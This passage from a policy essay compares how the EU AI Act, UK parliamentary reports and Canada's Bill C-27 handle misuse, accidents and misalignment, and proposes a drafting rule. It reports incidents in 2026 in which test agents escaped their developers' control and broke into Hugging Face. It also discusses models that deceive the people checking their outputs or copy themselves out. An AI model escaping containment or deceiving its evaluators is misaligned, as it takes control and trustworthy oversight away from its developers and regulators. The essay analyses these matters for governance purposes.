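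A broad category works well here because regulators hear about an incident early and can still learn later which risk was responsible. A company can report a blackout before it knows whether a criminal, an error or a misaligned model caused it. The first report can leave out the root cause, but the final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include it.

### The dispute over break-ins during testing

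The break-ins of summer 2026 showed a weakness in the AI Act that better definitions of risk would not have fixed. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and mainly involved an unreleased prototype.

The exemption suits product law and does little harm in cases of misuse and accidents. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access, unless they steal it, and a model cannot fail at a power company that has not bought it. But a misaligned model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, made nearly the same point to MLex (2026), saying that the risk "materializes with technological availability" and not when the public gets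 the model.

The European Commission's view of the incidents changed over the following months. On 31 July, senior officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Foo, 2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel that advises on the Act held a special meeting about "incidents of loss of control of models", according to the Commission. OpenAI's account of the break-in had shifted in much the same way.

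Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which concerns misalignment. Monitoring how customers use a model helps more with misuse. The office asked about the two subjects separately, although it enforces Article 55 for both.

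Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 applies to the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the matter the first test of the enforcement rules. OpenAI's best argument rests on the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the prototype fell under that exclusion, the duties for general-purpose models did not apply to it.

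The Commission has at least three possible answers, and none is certain to succeed.

It told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The first position seems to conflict with the Act, which defines placing on the market as first making a model available "on the Union market", and with the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide that describes research, development and prototyping before release as exempt. Lagodinsky said that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty".

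The Commission could also rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", because the agents reached the real world. But elsewhere the Act describes such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which suggests that the company must have planned it, and OpenAI had planned a closed test and lost control of it. American lawyers could have a similar argument over the AI Kill Switch Act, which exempts incidents during structured testing.

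Looking at the company's duties is more promising than looking at the prototype's status. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This argument is strongest for a model that is on sale or being prepared for sale. It might therefore be stronger against Anthropic, if any of the Claude models involved was on the European market at the time, than against OpenAI, whose prototype was never meant for customers.

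Before the break-ins, Pistillo (2025) had examined a closely related problem in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo, who works at Hobbhahn's group, Apollo Research, points out that companies may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". Pistillo therefore reads the Act as covering internal use unless a company built and uses the system only for scientific research. Recital 25 partly supports this reading, because it keeps other AI systems within the Act even when people use them for research.

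Pistillo's reading would help with one danger Kokotajlo described to the US Senate, in which AI systems build their successors inside a company. It may not help with the break-in at Hugging Face, because Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use is arguably exempt, and OpenAI could reply that its prototype was still being tested and not in use in the Union.

Timing is also a problem. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. That argument would help it less with the incident involving a German website, which MLex reported at the start of September, if that incident happened after the powers took effect.

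Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. It is hard to dispute that the law should avoid such a gap, but the present text gives his reading weaker support because the exemption does not mention escapes. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments could settle the matter by ending the exemption whenever a model under test affects a computer system outside the developer's control. This rule would not affect ordinary research, and applying it would not require deciding whether a misaligned model or a badly configured test was to blame.

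Even a win for the Commission would have limited effects. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose. This slightly understates its powers, since the Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But a recall wouldn't affect a prototype that nobody outside the company has. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

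### What the EU did about liability

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

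The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The directive fits accidents best, as the AI LEAD Act would in the United States. A family that lost a relative in the blackout in case B could sue without proving carelessness. The directive would also help the injured workers in case C, because a court can presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In misuse cases, a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because a criminal also contributed to the harm, but the victims in case A would still have to show that the model was defective. Hugging Face could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim and damage to purely professional property does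 not count. Without the AI Liability Directive, a company harmed by someone else's agent has to rely on the national law of each member state.

### Britain's committees

The British government separated the risks fairly clearly in 2023, when it prepared for its AI Safety Summit. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the risks for the summit to consider. The government's remedy for all three was to encourage the leading companies to publish their safety policies.

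The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out 12 "challenges" in its interim report on the governance of AI, published in August 2023. Some are risks, and others are policy matters such as copyright and access to computing power. Misuse appears in several of them. The challenge on misrepresentation concerns people who use AI to fake someone's words or behaviour, and the one on liability covers who should pay when third parties use a model to do harm. Bias, which belongs mostly with accidents, has its own challenge.

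The committee did not list misalignment as a separate challenge. The closest is the last on its list, the "existential challenge", which is the view that AI threatens human life. If that is possible, the committee wrote, "governance needs to provide protections for national security". This conflates two risks by using one to argue for a remedy to the other. National security agencies are good at stopping hostile people and governments. They might also be asked to test models for deception, but the committee did not explain why they should handle a machine that nobody could control. It did recommend a narrow AI bill, though mostly to keep Britain from falling behind the EU and the United States.

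The committee's final report, in May 2024, kept the 12 challenges and said more about testing. The committee was worried that some developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, and it wanted the next government to name them. Such access could help with any of the three risks. The committee also accepted that some models' workings will remain impossible to explain, and recommended checking their outputs instead. This advice is sensible for accidents, since a bank can check a loan model's decisions without understanding how it reaches them, but poor for misalignment, because a deceptive model may produce good outputs during the checks.

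The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models in February 2024, between the two Commons reports. It sorted risks by severity and likely timing. The immediate security risks were mostly familiar crimes made easier, including cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee judged catastrophic risks, involving many deaths and tens of billions of pounds of damage, unlikely within three years. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise in that time, and highly likely not to within a decade.

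A ranking by severity and timing helps a government decide what to do first, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, which depends on the cause. The Lords partly dealt with this by asking the government to publish a taxonomy of AI risks, along with warning signs for the catastrophic ones. They also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Their three-year timetable looks less reassuring now than in 2024. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere were nowhere near catastrophic, but they happened within those three years and involved agents that their developers had failed to control.

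Since then the British government has emphasised misuse. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. The institute kept working on loss of control, so the government's public explanation changed more than the research did. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI later that year, it asked mainly about privacy, discrimination and remedies for people whose rights AI had violated.

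Members of both Houses have raised loss of control more directly outside the committees. By December 2025 more than 100 had backed a statement, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, that called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The statement warned of extinction and said that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Like the Commons committee in 2023, it framed the risk in terms of security, but its remedy was better suited to loss of control, because binding rules could at least require developers to keep control of their models.

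### Canada's Bill C-27

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The bill died in January 2025, when the session of Parliament ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request.

The Act defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. It dealt separately with "biased output", meaning output that discriminates against people without justification. Whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and bias, and a minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

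Because this definition does not mention causes, it covers the victims of the pathogen, the blackout and the boiler explosion equally. But it covers only harm to an "individual". If the blackout in case B destroyed the power company's equipment, that damage would not count, although a householder's ruined freezer would. Hugging Face's losses would not count either. The definition also excludes damage to an election or to public trust, unless particular people also suffer harm.

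The bill's criminal offences did consider intent. One would have punished people who made an AI system available knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then happened. Another required an intent to defraud the public. The offences therefore separated malice from recklessness, but both depended on the supplier's state of mind, and a company could have been reckless about misuse, accidents or misalignment alike. A company could not have committed either offence by testing a model it never made available, so the bill shared the gap in the EU's AI Act.

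In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, offered the House of Commons industry committee amendments to the bill. He proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and separate duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments would have brought the bill closer to the European structure, in which accidents in particular settings have their own rules.

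Yoshua Bengio, one of two witnesses who spoke to the committee about more extreme dangers, told its members in February 2024 that AI might surpass human intelligence within two decades, or possibly within a few years. He urged them to pass the law quickly even if it was imperfect, and to create a registry of the most capable systems. A government can hardly test or restrict models it does not know about, though a registry by itself would not reduce any of the three risks.

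Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, wanted the law to forbid training above a certain level of computing power unless developers could show that the model would lack certain dangerous capabilities. He also wanted it to cover research and development explicitly, because other countries might steal a powerful model as soon as work on it began. His argument was about misuse, but a law that applied during development would have been at least as useful against misalignment. It would have dealt with misaligned models under test, the problem that the EU's AI Act ran into two years later.

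Canada's next government showed less interest in a broad law. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, its first minister for AI, said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The Commons ethics committee later began studying the challenges AI poses and how to regulate it.

### The three compared

European legislators and their expert drafters have separated the risks better than most American bills do, but mainly when describing them. Only some of the duties they set out reflect those distinctions.

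| Text | Risks named separately | Duties separated by risk | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Misuse and misalignment in a recital, but not in the binding definition | Partly. High-risk uses have their own rules, but Article 55 is the same for every systemic risk. | Misaligned models that do damage during testing |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with four specified risks and a detailed list of causes | Only in parts of the rules on evaluation and security | Accidents are not a specified risk, and the code is voluntary |
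| EU Product Liability Directive | No. It depends on a defect. | No | Harm to companies |
| Commons committee reports, 2023 and 2024 | Misuse and bias, but not misalignment | Hardly. Testing is meant to serve for most dangers. | Models that deceive the people checking their outputs |
| Lords committee report, 2024 | By severity and timing more than by cause | Partly, with warning signs for catastrophic risks and mandatory tests for some models | Precautions suited to each cause |
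| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Harm and biased output, whatever the cause | Only in its criminal offences, which depend on the supplier's state of mind | Harm to companies and society, and models that are never made available |

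## Why do legislators combine the categories, and when are they right to?

Legislators may combine misuse, accidents and misalignment because they confuse them. Those who understand the differences may still combine them because they are copying a bill that another state has passed, because their committee's powers are limited, or because a broad bill attracts more votes. Of these explanations, copying has the best evidence from AI bills. Most of the others rest partly on inference.

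### Copying

Two people who had seen Governor Hochul's edits to New York's RAISE Act said she wanted to replace the entire text with California's SB 53, almost word for word (Lapowsky, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, December 2025). The final version adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, whose definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act also shares much of California's wording.

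This was partly planned. CNHI quoted an objector who complained that Illinois legislators, by adding compulsory audits, were breaking a principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework". Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois bill, describing it as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the national standard. A company that operates in every state has an obvious reason to want the same text in each.

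Some of the same people were also involved in AI policy in both California and the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, notes that Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the code and the report that led to SB 53.

Copying explains why three states now have the same clause on unsupervised conduct, but not why California wrote it. The clause covers both a criminal's unattended agent and an agent that acts against everyone's wishes. Copying can also spread a useful distinction. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's original definition as covering weapons and autonomous conduct. New York had no separate category for models that evade control until it borrowed California's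 text.

### Committees and their witnesses

Because committees have different jurisdictions, a security committee might focus on attackers and a commerce committee on products. Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) gives some support to this. The House Judiciary Committee, which covers the courts and intellectual property, has held its AI hearings on intellectual property. According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*, a Siemens witness told the panel that industrial AI had halved machine downtime.

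But members evidently take their concerns with them from one committee to another. Maria Cantwell warned in the Commerce Committee about biological weapons, and Hawley told a Homeland Security subcommittee that AI agents are "a product".

The mood in Congress also changes. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the Senate Judiciary hearing of May 2023, full of proposals for licences and new agencies, with a much friendlier Senate hearing two years later. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, attributes the contrast to a change in priorities. But the later hearing was before the Commerce Committee, so the comparison cannot show whether the change in mood or the change of committee mattered more.

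The executive branch offers better evidence that institutions interpret problems to suit the tools they usually use. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that broad ethical statements often failed to turn into specific measures. Schiff suggests one possible reason, which is that agencies interpreted the questions through their traditional norms and instruments. None of the documents was a bill, so applying this to congressional committees is an inference. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 fits the pattern well, since the department could already use export law and described a possible jailbreak as an export problem.

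The choice of witnesses probably explains why legislators leave a category out better than it explains why they combine categories. Leach investigated industry influence in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings, and a committee that heard mostly from industry might never learn of a risk that industry didn't raise. But Bengio separated deliberate harm from misalignment in July 2023, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework still left misalignment out two months later. In a draft paper on Congress, not specific to AI, Dye finds that academics make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue first reaches the agenda. If AI follows the same pattern, legislators hear the most careful distinctions before they have drafted much.

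The choice of forum may also affect what states enact. *Regulating AI* cites research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have caused this, or states that already cared about consumers may have set up committees sooner.

### Remedies that wait for a problem

Political scientists have long doubted that legislators start with a problem and then look for a remedy. In the Multiple Streams Framework, which John Kingdon developed in the 1980s, problems, remedies and political conditions develop largely independently. Experts and advocates refine their favoured remedies for years. When a dramatic event or a change of government creates an opening, someone attaches a remedy to whatever problem is getting attention. The remedy may have been designed for a different problem.

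This explains quite well why legislators cite one risk to justify a remedy for another. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, whose programme is best suited to addressing misuse, and a year later they promoted it by pointing to swarms of rogue agents. Hawley first called AI a product when he was discussing chatbots that harm children.

The kill switch is a more complicated example. CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that the kill switch in SB 1047 had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Lieu and Moran introduced their federal kill switch bill a week after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. But a draft already existed, so the break-in may explain the attention the bill received but not why it was written.

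The way AI policy is framed also encourages legislators to combine the categories. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff identifies three prominent frames that people promote to define both the problem and its solution: economic, geopolitical and ethical. None of them separates misuse, accidents and misalignment. For example, a senator who sees AI mainly as a contest with China can discuss a stolen model, an unreliable weapon and an AI agent that ignores instructions in the same speech.

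### The need for a coalition

A bill that lists many dangers gives more people a reason to support it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), observes that a broad coalition for regulating AI seems to have formed around vastly different fears, from discriminatory software to AI-assisted biological attacks. The definition in S. 2938, which ranges from terrorism to labor markets, looks written for such a coalition.

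That is still an inference, because nobody has shown that any member supported S. 2938 because of its item on jobs. If anything, the record of enacted laws suggests the opposite, since SB 53 passed with a narrower definition than SB 1047, which failed. But the two bills also placed different duties on companies, and industry lobbying against SB 1047 largely targeted its duties.

### The case for broad categories

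Legislators are sometimes right to choose a broad category. The clearest reason is that people often have to act before they know what caused an incident. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, and a law that imposed different duties depending on whether a criminal or a runaway agent was responsible would have left everyone unsure which duties applied.

Definitions based on outcomes avoid this difficulty. techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) summarises a draft OECD definition of an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of a system leads to harm. The harm may be an injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of infrastructure or a violation of human rights. In draft guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) also advises against treating "incident" and "malfunction" as strictly distinct.

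An outcome is also easier to prove than a state of mind. A court can count deaths and add up damage without a theory of what an AI system wants. It would need such a theory to decide whether OpenAI's agents had been misaligned or had simply done what OpenAI asked, a question on which experts disagreed. If legislators write such a theory into a statute, it may be out of date within a few years.

Some measures also reduce more than one risk.

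| Measure | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Makes theft harder | Prevents accidental leaks, but not errors by the model | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Incident reporting | Shows regulators new methods of attack | Shows them failures that recur | Shows them unwanted behaviour, if somebody discovers it |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets employees report weak safeguards | Lets them report tests that managers skipped | Lets them report warning signs that managers ignored |

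These measures are common. In the CSIS comparison, every framework except Anthropic's proposal required security measures, and only the amended RAISE Act and the voluntary commitments made in Seoul omitted whistleblower protection. Most required incident reports.

Legislators have the strongest case for combining all three risks in whistleblower protection, because an employee can notice something wrong before anyone has classified it. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the employee monthly updates and send summaries to the company's directors every quarter, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The case is weaker for weight security, because it would not help the power company in case B, whose model misread its sensors even though the weights were secure.

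### The argument of Guha and co-authors

Guha and colleagues examine four common proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and argue that AI regulation has its own alignment problem. One part is what they call regulatory mismatch, in which a rule is unlikely to reduce the harm that prompted it. The other is conflict between goals. Regulators may want a model to be private, fair, explainable and accurate, but find they cannot have all four.

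Guha and colleagues' main example of mismatch concerns biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify possible pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. The study helped inspire proposals to license or restrict language models. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers and that an attacker could switch to a smaller model. They thought that inspecting gene synthesis laboratories outside the main industry group might do more good. Legislators should therefore first ask whether a harm is specific to AI or reveals a gap in some other law.

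The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, because it tested a chatbot from 2023 and today's models are far more capable. The question still matters, because a laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous virus will stop the amateur in case A whether the instructions came from a model or a library.

Legislators have good reason to keep the risks apart, because whether existing law is enough depends on the risk. Misuse usually breaks an existing criminal law, and an accident such as a blackout already falls under a utility regulator. But for misalignment, no older agency has the job of finding out whether a model deceives its developer. A legislator who asks about "AI risk" as a whole may conclude that existing law is enough, because it is nearly enough for misuse and accidents.

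A broad bill also makes it easy to overlook conflicts between goals. Guha and colleagues note that open models make bias easier to find and correct, while restrictions on open models may keep dangerous abilities from criminals. A rule that reduces some accidents, such as biased outputs, may therefore increase misuse. Alignment techniques that make a model more obedient to whoever is using it may also increase misuse. A bill that promises "safety" can leave these tradeoffs to the companies, which have their own interests.

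Guha and colleagues set aside whether Congress could pass a given scheme, so their article doesn't answer the argument from coalitions. They concede that legislators who try to settle every detail may disagree and pass nothing, as has happened with privacy for a decade. In that case, a vague law may be the only one that can pass. This is a fair defence of a vague statement of purpose, but a less convincing one of a vague duty that a company has to carry out.

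### Incident reporting and testing compared

The two sides disagree least about incident reporting. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend it, because companies learn about new dangers before the government does. The case for a broad reporting trigger is strong. OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, so if it had been required to choose between misuse, accident and misalignment on a form due within 72 hours, it might well have chosen wrong.

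A broad reporting trigger can produce too many reports. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, and its model breaks an instruction in one out of 10,000. If the company had to report everything that S. 2938 calls a loss-of-control scenario, it would have to file 10,000 reports a day. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or excessive duties discourage people from reporting and overwhelm regulators with poor data. They would require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, and let people report lesser ones voluntarily.

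A rule based on outcomes works better for accidents and misuse than for misalignment, whose early signs may harm nobody. For example, the agent that an OpenAI team saw using a message board in late May had injured no one. New York's original RAISE Act would have required a report once a developer had "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but Lapowsky writes that California's language requires one only after harm has occurred. Lapowsky slightly overstates this, because the deception clause in California's SB 53 can apply even if nobody is hurt. That clause is a sensible exception, and it works by naming the behaviour that matters.

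Someone also has to establish the cause later. CSET proposes that every report state the type of incident, the severity of the harm, who was affected, technical data and the circumstances, and suggests an investigative board to find the root causes of significant incidents, much as crash investigators do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats a reporting system's purpose as one of seven choices its designers must make. If the purpose is to choose better remedies, a regulator needs to know the cause eventually, though not within three days.

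A broad category does the most damage in testing before release. Suppose a law requires a developer to "test for catastrophic risk", and the developer runs 1,000 tests, of which 900 are jailbreak attempts, 90 measure reliability and ten check for deception. The model fails all ten deception tests and ten of the others. It has still passed 98 percent of the tests, and a summary with only that figure would make it look safe. The developer might have chosen that mixture innocently, because jailbreaking tests are easy to run in bulk.

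Real bills leave room for this. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework requires testing without specifying what the tests should look for. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it. Independent audits would not necessarily help. According to CNHI, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader objected that nothing in a draft of SB 315 would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then specified who could be an auditor and what an audit should include, but a qualified auditor who is an expert on hacking may still know little about deceptive models or power grids.

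Supporters of broad wording can rightly reply that a detailed list of tests would soon be out of date. But Congress could leave the tests to a regulator and still name misuse, accidents and misalignment in the statute, since those categories change much more slowly.

### A rule for drafters

The comparison suggests a fairly simple rule. *A bill should name the risks separately wherever the person who has to comply would need to do something different about each one. Where the same action serves for all of them, the bill can define the danger by its outcome.*

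Drafters should apply the rule to each duty rather than to the bill as a whole. A single duty to protect model weights is enough if it covers threats from the company's own models as well as outside thieves, because the protections are much the same. Strict liability can also be broad, because the company pays whatever the cause. A duty to take "reasonable safeguards", as in the AI Agent Accountability Act, should name the risks, because refusing criminals' requests and containing the company's own agents require different safeguards. An export control needs to name misuse by foreign states, since it can do little about anything else.

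A clause that followed the rule might read like this invented example:

> A developer shall report any event in which its model causes death, serious injury or serious damage, whatever the cause. The final report shall state whether the cause was a person's deliberate use of the model, an error, conduct by the model that neither the developer nor the user wanted, or a combination of these. Before release, the developer shall test for each of these causes separately and publish each result.

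The last sentence would have exposed the ten failed deception tests. The words "or a combination" also matter, because the break-in at Hugging Face involved both misaligned agents and a faulty test environment.

Published guidance for drafters is scarce, and none of it uses these three categories. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University comes closest. It urges policymakers to start with a particular harm, map the people, organisations and software that contribute to it, and then decide where to intervene. It recommends that companies deploying AI assess their own uses of it rather than "systemic risks", and calls for bringing in outside experts whom developers lack. It also draws a lesson from car makers, who must plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when the contract forbids it.

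This method suits the power grid in case B very well. A map would show the decision to connect the model to the switches, which a test of the model alone would miss. The method suits misalignment less well, because the essay casts doubt on rules that focus on models, and an unwanted aim is a property of the model.

Of actual bills, S. 2938 comes closest to the rule, because it requires the Department of Energy to match its recommended responses to the risks it has identified. Congress could hold itself to the same requirement without a new law. A committee's report on a bill could include a short table listing each danger, its cause and the duty meant to reduce it, which would make any missing entry hard to overlook.
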